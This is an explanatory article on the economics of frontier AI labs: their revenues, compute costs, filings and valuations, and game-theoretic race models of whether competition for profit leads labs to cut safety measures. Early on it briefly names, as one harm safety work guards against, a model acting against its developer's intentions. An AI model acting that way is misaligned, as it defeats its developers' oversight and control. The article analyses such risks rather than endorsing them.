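# Commercial value of frontier AI and firms' willingness to accept costly safety measures

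## How an AI company weighs profit against a safety measure

Frontier labs are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They expect very large revenues from these models, but the models can also do harm. For example, a customer might use one to break into computer networks, or a model might act against its developer's intentions. A safety measure is anything a lab does to make such harm less likely or less severe. These measures include testing before release, filters that block dangerous requests, security against theft of the model, research into why models misbehave, and delay. All of them cost something. People who study the industry disagree about whether the prospect of large profits makes a lab more or less willing to bear that cost, and much depends on the form the cost takes.

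### What a lab sells and what it pays for

A frontier lab mostly sells the use of its models. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar (2026), describes how the company offers subscriptions for individuals and workplaces, a free version partly funded by advertising, and access through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. API customers typically pay by the token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word, so their bills grow with their use. In January, Friar expected the next phase to be agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. By September, according to Friar (2026) in *The Work Now Within Reach*, OpenAI was already selling agents.

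An AI lab's biggest cost is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity it uses to train and run its models. *Company spending breakdown*, by the research group Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending in 2025 at about $9.7 billion. This includes $4.1 billion on compute for research and training and $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers, which leaves $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. Epoch based these estimates on press reports of the company's projections and calls them somewhat speculative, but compute would still be the largest cost even if the figures were wrong by a fair amount. Spending has since grown, and Epoch's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026 alone.

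The SEC (2024), the US securities regulator, defines revenue as the dollar value of all the products and services a company sold. Operating profit is what remains after the company has paid the costs of making its products and running the business, but before interest and tax. In the sample accounts in the SEC's *What is an income statement?*, a company with revenue of $835,000 spends $250,000 on the goods it sold and $210,000 on overheads, leaving an operating profit of $375,000. A frontier lab must also subtract its research spending, which can turn that profit into a loss. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), citing the company's filing for a stock-market listing, reports that Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $17.0 billion.

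A company's valuation is what investors think the whole company is worth. For a listed company, it is the share price times the number of shares; for a private one, people usually use the price investors paid in the latest funding round. Because investors pay for profits they expect later, a company can run at a loss for years and still be worth a great deal. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) points out that Uber, the taxi app, ran up a deficit of $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year. A lab's profit this year is therefore a poor guide to how much a safety measure or a disaster could cost it.

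### Four forms of cost

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) give an early list of what careful development costs a company. The list includes money for testing and research, weaker product performance, revenue from products the company declines to build, and the loss of any advantage from being first. All three worked at OpenAI at the time, before the company had much to sell. Compute is now such a large part of the budget that it makes sense to sort the costs slightly differently.

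A **fixed-cost measure** is a safety measure whose cost does not grow with the lab's revenue. For example, a team that tests models for dangerous abilities costs roughly the same whether the lab has ten million customers or a billion.

Other measures take **compute from other uses**. Safety researchers run experiments on the same chips that could train the next model or serve customers. Friar calls compute "the scarcest resource in AI" and says that OpenAI's revenue tracks it, with about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2025 and annualized revenue of more than $20 billion. That is a little over $10 billion a year per gigawatt, so setting aside a tenth of a gigawatt for safety work would forgo roughly $1 billion a year. This estimate is crude, because the next gigawatt might earn less than the average and because revenue also pays for compute. Still, a lab that is turning customers away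 for lack of chips loses revenue, in addition to paying for electricity, when it gives chips to a safety team.

**Lost sales** are a third form of cost. Askell and colleagues give the example of a company that declines to build a facial recognition system because of what it could do to civil liberties. A frontier lab faces a milder version every day. A filter that stops dangerous biology questions will also stop some harmless ones, and some of the biologists who asked them will switch to a competitor. Askell and colleagues also describe a speed limit on self-driving cars as a performance cost, and it reduces sales revenue too, because customers pay less for a product that does less.

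The last form is **delay cost**, the profit and market position that a lab loses by training or releasing a model later. It can be large because a model does not stay at the top for long. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and replaced it as its flagship about four months later, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that in those four months OpenAI earned about $6 billion across all its products and kept about $2 billion after paying for the compute to serve customers, while it had spent about $5 billion on research in the four months before the launch. They compare such models to infrastructure that loses its value fast. If the date when a rival overtakes a model is fixed, releasing it 30 days late loses nearly a quarter of a four-month life like GPT-5's.

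### The basic test

Suppose for now that a lab cares only about profit. It will accept a safety measure when the measure costs less than the fall in the lab's own expected losses plus the profit on any sales the measure brings. In symbols:

$$C < (p_0 - p_1)\,L + S$$

Here $C$ is the full cost of the measure, including profit forgone. The chance of a serious accident or misuse is $p_0$ without the measure and $p_1$ with it. $L$ is what the lab itself would lose if the harm happened, through damages, fines, lost customers and a lower valuation. $S$ is the profit on extra sales.

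$S$ can be more than a nominal amount. In the mathematical model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), businesses that build on an AI model bear costs when it misbehaves. They will therefore pay more for access to a safer one, which gives the provider a reason to invest in safety. This incentive exists only to the extent that buyers can tell a safe model from an unsafe one. Askell and colleagues doubt that most can, because customers cannot inspect a complex model directly.

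The inequality leaves out harm to anyone other than the lab. Such harm is an externality, which is a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the firm that causes it. Askell and colleagues illustrate the idea with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles for a possible brake fault, which could have injured pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers. If $H$ is the harm to outsiders, someone weighing the measure for society as a whole would replace $L$ with $L + H$, and would therefore accept some measures that the lab turns down.

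Lawsuits and fines exist partly to move some of $H$ into $L$, but they do this badly when nobody can show who caused the damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, says that AI companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread thinly, arrive late or are hard to trace to their source. A company also cannot lose more than it is worth, so once a catastrophe is large enough to wipe out that value, any further harm costs its owners nothing extra.

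Real companies have motives besides profit. Askell and colleagues find it implausible that a company would care only about profit, but they assume this as a worst case because they expect other motives to rarely conflict with safety. The law sometimes recognizes those other motives. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) tells investors that the company must balance their financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose. The filing's cover pages do not specify how much weight those other interests get when serving them is expensive.

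### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A lab has revenue of $200 million a day, or $73 billion a year. It is considering a testing budget of $500 million a year, which equals two and a half days' revenue. It is also considering delaying a new model by 30 days. The model would add 20 percent to revenue, so the delay would cost $40 million a day in lost sales, or $1.2 billion in total.

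If a disaster would cost the lab $20 billion, and testing cuts the chance of one over the year from 5 percent to 2 percent, the lab's expected losses fall by $600 million. That is more than the $500 million the testing costs, so the testing is worthwhile for the lab even if it brings in no new customers. The delay would give the lab time to fix what the tests found, cutting the chance from 2 percent to 1 percent. This would save the lab an expected $200 million, less than the delay would cost it. But if the same disaster would also cost outsiders $200 billion, the delay would reduce total expected losses by $2.2 billion. That is more than the delay costs, so it is worthwhile for society even though the lab would expect to lose money on it.

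Strictly, the test should count lost profit rather than lost sales, because a lab that sells less also spends less on serving customers. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's margin after the cost of compute was about 30 percent in the GPT-5 period. At that margin, $1.2 billion in lost sales is $360 million in lost profit. If the lab has already signed contracts for the chips and must pay for them anyway, the loss is closer to the full $1.2 billion, but the delay fails the test at either figure.

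Next, let the lab's revenue double while everything else about the two measures stays the same.

| Measure | Cost at $200 million a day | Cost at $400 million a day |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly testing budget | $500 million (2.5 days' revenue) | $500 million (1.25 days' revenue) |
| 30-day delay | $1.2 billion in sales (6 days' revenue) | $2.4 billion in sales (6 days' revenue) |

The testing now takes up half as large a share of income, while the delay costs twice as many dollars. Refused sales and diverted compute also tend to cost more, because each customer turned away and each chip set aside would have earned more.

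As a rough rule, a richer lab will test more and wait less, but the inequality compares a measure's dollar value with its dollar cost, and the lab's wealth does not enter it directly. The result depends on whether $L$, the lab's loss in a disaster, grows too. If the larger lab would lose $40 billion, the testing is worth $1.2 billion to it and passes easily. The delay is worth $400 million against $2.4 billion in lost sales, which is the same ratio as before but twice the gap. If $L$ stays at $20 billion, the testing passes by the same margin as before, while the delay is worth only $200 million against the same $2.4 billion. Commercial success would make the lab more willing to wait only if $L$ grew faster than revenue. That could happen if, for instance, investors came to value the company mainly for profits many years away.

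### What rivals add

The $1.2 billion figure also depends on an assumption about other companies. If no competitor offers a better alternative, many customers will wait the 30 days, and part of the revenue will be delayed rather than lost. But if a rival releases an equally good model in the second week, the lab may also lose existing customers. Competitive intensity is how much a firm loses to rivals when it slows down. It depends on how many rivals there are, how close behind they are, and how easily customers can switch. Askell and colleagues note that it may be low in some markets, since latecomers can learn from a leader's research and mistakes, and they describe their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios.

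Rivalry also makes a lab's calculation differ from society's in a second way. When a customer switches labs, the first lab loses revenue, but most of that money goes to the other lab and is not lost to society. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a mathematical model of the race between labs, separates the externality, which is the risk that a lab imposes on others by hurrying, from the contest for the prize, which is the extra profit the winner earns over a loser. A law that made labs pay for all the harm they cause would deal with the externality but not the contest.

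Writers disagree about how profit affects safety. One view is that the race for profit erodes safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that competition may distort the costs and benefits of developing AI responsibly. Another view is that profit gives labs reasons to pay for safety, since customers will pay for models they can trust and a valuable company has more to lose from a disaster. A third is that labs will bear the larger costs only under a rule that binds every competing lab. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's position on slowing down this way.

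## How much frontier AI is expected to earn, and for whom

Estimates of what AI is worth can refer to very different sums. Suppose an AI agent does legal research that would have cost a law firm $1,000 in staff time, and the firm pays a lab $50 for it. The value to society is the $1,000 saved, less the cost of running the model. The lab's revenue is $50. If the lab spends $35 on compute and $10 on research and staff, its profit is $5. These numbers are invented, but the real gaps are also wide, and a lab deciding on a safety measure considers its expected profit rather than revenue or value to society.

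### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic had to publish its accounts to sell shares to the public in November 2026. Its yearly revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Prokerala's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). Rijo reports from the amended filing that revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was $16.956 billion, up from $1.382 billion a year earlier. Auditors have not yet checked the 2026 quarterly figures.

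Anthropic's revenue growth is slowing but remains fast. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that revenue rose about 47 percent from the previous quarter, after rising about 144 percent the quarter before. Four quarters of 47 percent growth would still multiply revenue more than fourfold. Anthropic tells investors not to count on growth continuing at past rates, or at all.

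Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses. About 250 customers spent more than $10 million each in the year to September. The five largest accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or more than $8 billion (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Anthropic also estimates that 5 to 7 percent of this year's revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. On nine months' revenue of $33.2 billion, that is roughly $2 billion, which gives some idea of the sales at stake when the company enforces its policies.

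Anthropic's profitability depends on the accounting measure. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The company attributes the loss to $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than compute under long contracts, and a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Excluding the donation charge and staff pay in shares, its operating margin was 15 percent in the third quarter, down from 19 percent. This adjusted margin slightly overstates profitability, because paying staff in shares reduces the other owners' stakes.

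The net loss looks far worse, at $41.97 billion in 2025, $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 and $23.3 billion in the third quarter. The filing's figures show that most of it came from the company's convertible notes, though press reports have also blamed computing costs. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. When the company becomes more valuable, so do the shares it will have to hand over, and it records the increase as a loss even though it pays out no cash. This charge made up $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion loss in the first half of 2026. The operating loss, which includes computing costs, was $693 million, less than 1 percent of the total.

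Running costs also cannot explain Anthropic's loss of nearly $42 billion in 2025, since Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $9.7 billion in total that year. In the first half of 2026, the business took in $3.9 billion more cash than it paid out on operations. Mowshowitz calls the company profitable on that basis and points out that the notes have in effect already become shares. Given the third quarter, it might be fairer to describe the company as roughly breaking even while growing very fast.

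Anthropic's larger financial risk is its purchase commitments and leases, which total about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Some $448 billion of that is due before the end of 2030. Spread evenly over the four and a quarter years from September 2026, this is about $105 billion a year, compared with $68 billion in annualized third-quarter revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments outside the stated total. Anthropic therefore needs to keep growing to make these payments, which are due even if it releases a model late.

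### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI is private, so most of its figures come from leaks. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Bloomberg report based on an anonymous source, puts third-quarter revenue at $10 billion, up nearly 50 percent on the second quarter. Growth seems to have stopped since then. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before. That was about 20 percent below the company's internal forecast, which must have been a little over $60 billion.

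Annualized revenue is the sales from a short period, perhaps a month, scaled up to a year. When a company is growing, this figure is higher than four times its quarterly revenue, which is how OpenAI could report a $10 billion quarter and a $50 billion annual rate at the same time. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the rate.

Reports of OpenAI's losses differ. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), a Chinese financial site's summary of the leaks, gives a third-quarter operating loss of $10.9 billion and an adjusted operating margin of minus 109 percent. Landymore's *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026) gives a loss of $13.5 billion. A margin of minus 109 percent on $10 billion of revenue is a loss of $10.9 billion, so the smaller figure is probably the adjusted one, and the larger may include costs such as staff shares. By either figure,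 OpenAI spent more than two dollars for each dollar it earned. It expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, and a source told Forlini that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for almost three years at that rate.

OpenAI has also signed up for about $750 billion of compute by the end of the decade, according to *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026), a Korean account of the Journal's report. The table below compares the two labs. Anthropic's valuation is implied by its share price at the November sale, and OpenAI's comes from a funding round it is still struggling to complete.

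| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | about $10 billion |
| Growth on previous quarter | 47% | nearly 50% |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |
| Commitments | $895 billion in all | about $750 billion this decade |
| Valuation | about $1.5 trillion | $1.25 trillion |
| Valuation divided by four times quarterly revenue | 22 | 31 |

The revenue row somewhat overstates Anthropic's lead. Nearly half of Anthropic's sales go through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic counts the full amount customers pay. OpenAI counts only its own share of sales through some partners. If the marketplaces kept a fifth of those sales (a hypothetical figure), Anthropic's revenue for the quarter would still be about $15 billion.

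### What the technology giants are spending

The labs pay much of their revenue to the companies that own the data centres and make the chips. Anthropic has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud business alone. These suppliers are spending even more than the labs. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) lists planned 2026 spending of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, Google's parent, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. Together they plan to spend up to $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025.

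The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reports that free cash flow, the cash a company generates from its operations minus what it spends on buildings and equipment, has turned negative at Alphabet and Meta. Goldman Sachs expects investment of over $7 trillion in five years. A 10 percent return on $7 trillion would be $700 billion a year, not counting the cost of replacing worn-out chips. Anthropic and OpenAI together now have revenue of about $108 billion a year, based on third-quarter revenue multiplied by four. The big technology companies also use their data centres for advertising, search and ordinary cloud computing, so AI labs need not supply the whole return, but the investment plans still rely on a great deal of growth.

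### Working backwards from a valuation

Share prices reflect how much profit investors expect. Anthropic (2026) announced that its offering was 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026), citing CNBC, bases that valuation on a fully diluted share count, which includes shares that people could still claim through options and similar rights.

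To turn this into a revenue figure one has to assume what investors want. Suppose they want a return of 12 percent a year for the risk, the company pays no dividends, and in five years it has become an ordinary successful technology company whose shares trade at 25 times annual earnings. Suppose it then pays tax at 21 percent and has an operating margin of 30 percent. All of these are assumptions made for illustration, not forecasts by Anthropic or its bankers. The required revenue is

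$$R = \frac{V\,(1+r)^n}{M\,(1-t)\,m}$$

where $V$ is today's valuation, $r$ the yearly return, $n$ the number of years, $M$ the multiple of earnings, $t$ the tax rate and $m$ the operating margin.

The valuation must first grow from $1.5 trillion to about $2.64 trillion. At 25 times earnings, that implies after-tax earnings of about $106 billion a year, or $134 billion before tax. Earning that much at a 30 percent margin requires revenue of about $446 billion. For comparison, Microsoft's revenue in its 2025 financial year was about $282 billion.

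| Operating margin in 2031 | Revenue needed | Multiple of current revenue | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (Anthropic's adjusted margin now) | $892 billion | 13 | 67% |
| 30% | $446 billion | 6.6 | 46% |
| 45% (about Microsoft's) | $297 billion | 4.4 | 34% |

These growth rates are far below what Anthropic has achieved so far, though few companies have sustained them for five years from a base of $68 billion. The required revenue also depends heavily on the inputs. If the shares traded at 40 times earnings in 2031, revenue of $279 billion would be enough at the middle margin. But Forlini reports that the shares had risen 45 percent above the offer price by December 4, which raises every revenue figure in the table by 45 percent.

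Investors applied similar reasoning to the funding round in May. *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reported that valuation on annualized revenue of $47 billion. The same steps give a required revenue of about $287 billion in five years. Even specialists had little information at that point. In a June analysis of Anthropic, PitchBook (2026), which sells data on private firms, had to estimate net revenue retention, which compares existing customers' current spending with what they spent a year ago. It chose 140 percent, with an upper bound of 170 percent, but the filing later reported about 900 percent. An error that large in one input is a reason to treat any valuation model here with caution, including the one above.

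### What the economy might gain

Estimates of the gain to the whole economy vary even more than company valuations do. Acemoglu (2024), an economist at MIT, gave a low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He estimated that about 20 percent of the work in the US economy was exposed to AI and that about 23 percent of that would be worth automating within ten years, which is 4.6 percent of all work. AI would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14 percent. Multiplying that saving by the 4.6 percent share gives a productivity rise of roughly 0.7 percent over the whole decade.

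A year earlier, the Goldman Sachs economists Briggs and Kodnani (2023) had published a much larger figure in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*. They thought AI could eventually do up to a quarter of current work and could raise world output by 7 percent, or nearly $7 trillion a year, over ten years.

More recent estimates still differ widely. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) that AI would raise US output by 1.5 percent by 2035. Some leaders of frontier labs talk of economic growth of 10 to 20 percent a year, according to *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), by the think tank CNAS. Ten years at those rates would make the economy 2.6 to 6.2 times as large.

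| Estimate | Gain after about ten years |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.7% (productivity) |
| Penn Wharton | 1.5% |
| Briggs and Kodnani | 7% |
| Some lab leaders | 160% to 520% |

The first three rows differ mainly in how much work AI is assumed to take on and how soon. Acemoglu counts only tasks that firms will find it profitable to automate within the decade, and he bases the savings on experiments in which chatbots from 2022 and 2023 helped people write and answer customers. Briggs and Kodnani assume that AI will spread much further and that most of the workers it displaces will find other productive work.

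The gap between these rows and the last one has a different cause. The lower estimates assume that AI makes existing work cheaper once, while the lab leaders expect it to do research too, including research on better AI, so that each improvement brings the next one sooner. Many economists answer that the slowest step will hold everything else back. For example, suppose AI did half of all the work in the economy instantly and for free, while the other half took people as long as before. If production needed both halves in fixed proportion, the same workforce could produce twice as much. That gain would happen once, and growth would then depend on how fast AI could take over the remaining half. CNAS cites the supply of chips and data centres as one such limit and the slow spread of past technologies as another.

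The lowest estimates now look too low. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue of $108 billion a year is about 0.1 percent of world output, and businesses presumably buy AI because it is worth more to them than it costs. If it is worth several times the price, those two companies' customers have already received a fair part of the gain that Acemoglu expected over ten years. This comparison is rough, since his estimate was for the United States and some buyers may be experimenting at a loss. It is also not evidence for growth of 10 percent a year, which no large economy's statistics show yet. CNAS reports that researchers have begun to find effects on productivity and employment in US data, but that other economists dispute them.

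### Does the profit go to the leader?

How profit is divided among labs may matter more for safety than the total. If ten labs would each earn $20 billion a year regardless of who was ahead, none would lose much by waiting a month. If the leading lab would earn $200 billion and the others nothing, a month's delay might determine which lab gets the money. Industry profit is the same in both cases, but the prize for being ahead is zero in the first and $200 billion in the second. In mathematical models of the race, labs hurry in response to that prize.

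Judging by past technologies, the labs as a group will probably keep only a small share of the value they create. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, Nordhaus (2004) used US data for 1948 to 2001 to estimate that inventors kept about 2.2 percent of the value of new technology as profit above a normal return on their investment. Competitors copy new ideas, which lowers prices and passes nearly all the benefit to customers.

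That makes Anthropic's valuation look ambitious. The worked example required after-tax earnings of $106 billion a year. If this were 2.2 percent of the value Anthropic created, Anthropic would have to create about $4.8 trillion a year, more than two-thirds of what Briggs and Kodnani expected from AI worldwide. Investors must therefore expect AI to create much more value than Briggs and Kodnani did, or expect Anthropic to keep a much larger share than most inventors have. The $106 billion and Nordhaus's 2.2 percent are only partly comparable, because the earnings would include a normal return on the money invested, which Nordhaus leaves out. His figure is also an average over all kinds of innovation, and most inventions are easier to copy than a model that takes billions of dollars of compute to train.

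Prices at the labs are already falling. According to Anthropic's filing, price reductions on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off its revenue growth between the second and third quarters. Revenue still grew by $5.4 billion, so lower prices have slowed growth but not stopped it. Open-weight models could push prices down further. Their developers publish the trained model, so anyone with suitable computers can run it without paying the developer for each use. Amazon released one, Ergo, in early December. CNAS considers it very uncertain how much of the market will go to open-weight models and to AI that is merely "good enough". If good-enough AI can handle most office work, the best model will command a premium in only a small part of the market.

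Sales in 2026 have closely followed the quality of the latest model. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower third quarter to a run of Opus models that users disliked and to OpenAI's impressive Astra. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly half that quarter, helped by steep price cuts. Then users gave GPT-6.2 a poor reception and OpenAI's revenue stopped growing, while Google's new Neon model began to take market share. The market looks highly competitive rather than winner-take-all, with no lasting winner so far. The lab with the better model does win business, but the advantage changed hands within months, much as it did after GPT-5, and Anthropic still grew by 47 percent in the quarter when it fell behind.

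The best sign of lasting advantage is Anthropic's 900 percent net revenue retention, which means that existing customers together spend nine times as much as they did a year earlier. A company that has built its software around one model, tested it and trained its staff on it has reasons to stay, which would protect a leader from a slightly better rival. But these customers may just be using far more AI of every kind, including OpenAI's. Cloud marketplaces also make switching easier, since a business can often choose another lab's model under the same contract.

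Automated AI research is the strongest reason to think that the future will differ from 2026. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to rivals if it fails. Rijo reports that the amended version adds a warning to investors that Anthropic may "imminently" reach the point its safety framework defines as dramatically faster progress due to AI. Suppose a lab is three months ahead when AI makes its research four times as fast. Over the next three months it makes a year's progress at the old pace, while its rival makes three months' worth. If the rival then gets the same speed-up, it is still three months behind, but those three months now represent a year's improvement at the old pace, which customers may care about. The gap could keep widening if the extra speed also brings the leader more revenue and compute. It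 could also close if rivals learn from the leader's published results and products, or if all labs run short of chips for experiments.

CNAS also raises the possibility that companies will earn money from AI indirectly, by using it in their own businesses. A lab with a large lead might then keep its best model to itself and use it to run other businesses, rather than sell the same advantage to its rivals' customers at a falling price. This would let it keep much more than 2 percent, though no lab has yet shown such profits.

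Investors valued Anthropic and OpenAI within about 20 percent of each other in November. This might mean that they expect two lasting winners, or that they expect only one and have little idea which it will be. In the second case, one company's setback should raise the other's value, so watching how Anthropic's shares move when OpenAI releases a much better model could help show which explanation is right.

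Records of what individual customers spend would be better evidence. If businesses that already use Anthropic keep buying from it in the two quarters after a rival overtakes it, switching costs are real. If they leave, the leader's profit lasts only as long as its lead. For automated research, the evidence to collect is how many months the second-best lab and open-weight developers each take to match the leader as AI does more of the work. If the lag stays at a few months while the leader's margin shrinks, that would favour Nordhaus's pattern. If the lag and the margin both grew, the leader would stand to win close to the whole market.

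## The view that a race for profit makes firms cut safety

If the leading lab stands to win most of the market, every lab has a reason to hurry. Suppose two labs are close to the same breakthrough and each would like three more months of testing. Each would wait if it knew the other would, but a lab that waits alone may lose the market to its rival. So both skip the tests, and they run a higher risk without either gaining on the other. Since 2013, several groups of researchers have modeled this situation mathematically. Their models show which assumptions the argument needs and whether a bigger prize makes the problem worse, but they are not evidence about how labs behave. The figures in the examples below are invented unless otherwise noted.

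### A race between two firms

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's skill at building AI, its capability $c$, is a random number between 0 and $\mu$. Each team then chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, $c - s$, finishes first, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.

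The number $\mu$ sets how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If $\mu$ is 10, a team that drops every precaution gains one point, while skill can separate teams by up to ten. If $\mu$ is 0.5, a weak team that takes no precautions always beats a strong one that takes all of them.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and $1 - e$ if a rival wins safely. Armstrong and his co-authors call $e$ the enmity between teams. At $e = 0$ a team does not mind who wins, and at $e = 1$ a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Companies can have high enmity without disliking each other. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the model to firms, suggests that a firm might prefer a rival's success to a disaster because being first is not worth very much, or because a disaster would damage the wider economy. In money terms,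 enmity is the prize divided by what a winner would lose in a disaster:

$$e = \frac{W - F}{W - Z}$$

Here $W$ is what a firm earns if it wins safely, $F$ is what it earns if its rival wins safely, and $Z$ is what it has left after a disaster.

Take two firms with $\mu = 1$. The winner earns $100 billion, the loser earns $20 billion, and a disaster leaves both with nothing, so enmity is 0.8. Neither firm knows yet how capable it is. If both take full precautions, each wins half the time and expects $60 billion. Now one of them cuts its safety level from 1 to 0.9. Its chance of winning rises from 50 to 59.5 percent, and its expected payoff is

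$$0.595 \times 0.9 \times 100 + 0.405 \times 20 \approx 61.7$$

or $61.7 billion, even after allowing for a one-in-ten chance of disaster whenever it wins. The cut pays, and the rival has the same reason to make one.

The cutting stops at a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no firm gains by changing its own choice alone. A small cut of size $\varepsilon$ raises a team's chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$. The same cut adds $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster in the $1/n$ of cases that the team would have won anyway, where $n$ is the number of teams. The gain and the loss balance when

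$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. In the example $s$ is 0.625, so the chance of disaster is 37.5 percent. Each firm still wins half the time, but it now expects $37.5 billion instead of $60 billion.

### More rivals, and more knowledge of them

With five firms instead of two, the formula gives a safety level of 0.25 and a 75 percent chance of disaster. Each firm wins only one race in five, so cutting safety puts fewer of its wins at risk. Cutting safety also raises its chance of winning by as much as it did with two firms.

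Knowledge about capabilities also raises the risk in this model. In the two-firm example, the chance of disaster is 37.5 percent when nobody knows any team's capability, 63 percent when each firm knows only its own, and 59 percent when each also knows the other's.

Suppose first that a firm knows only its own strength. Strong firms take more precautions than weak ones, which uses up part of their advantage and brings the firms' scores closer together. When scores are closer, a small cut in precautions is more likely to put a firm ahead of its rival, so firms of every strength cut further.

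If everyone's capability is public, the race is far more dangerous when the follower is close behind, because the leader then has to cut safety further to stay ahead. If the leader is 0.4 ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.7, the follower could overtake by dropping to just under 0.3. It would then expect about $30 billion, against $14 billion if it let the leader win. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.5. The follower would then have to drop to 0.1 to win, and it expects $10 billion whether or not it does so. With a lead of only 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.125.

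These results are less robust than the one about enmity. Even in the original model, extra teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because weak teams are the ones that take risks and they are less likely to win a crowded race. In a different model, Polborn (2025) finds that two competitors are enough to create the danger and that adding more makes competitors less reckless. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) describes later work in which making capabilities public usually reduces the risk, except in a fierce race where cutting safety almost guarantees a win.

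### Speed and safety from one budget

In Armstrong's model, teams can be as safe as they like if they accept a lower score. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead gives each firm a fixed amount of resources, such as chips and researchers, to divide between speed and safety. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Resources put into safety lower the chance that AGI ends in "doom", the model's term for a catastrophe for everyone, but they also slow the firm down and so reduce its chance of being first.

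If the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry as a whole moves toward speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Suppose, as a simplification, that a firm's chance of being first equals its share of the resources the industry puts into speed. A lone developer that moves a researcher from safety to speed finishes sooner, but it was already certain to be first. If two firms each put 50 units into speed, one more unit raises a firm's chance from 50 to 50.5 percent. If ten firms each put in 10, one more unit raises a firm's chance from 10 to 10.9 percent, which is almost twice the gain. Each of the ten firms also has less reason to worry about its own system's safety, because it will probably not be the one that builds AGI.

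More firms therefore mean a higher chance of doom, and at some point AGI stops being worth having even for the winner. Suppose a safe AGI earns the winner $100 billion and the others nothing, while doom costs every firm $200 billion. If the chance of doom is 20 percent, winning is worth $40 billion on average. At 40 percent, winning loses $20 billion on average, and all the firms would be better off if nobody built AGI. But if one firm drops out and a rival wins, the chance of doom is still 40 percent, and the firm that dropped out expects to lose $80 billion. It therefore stays in the race, because it would expect to lose less by winning.

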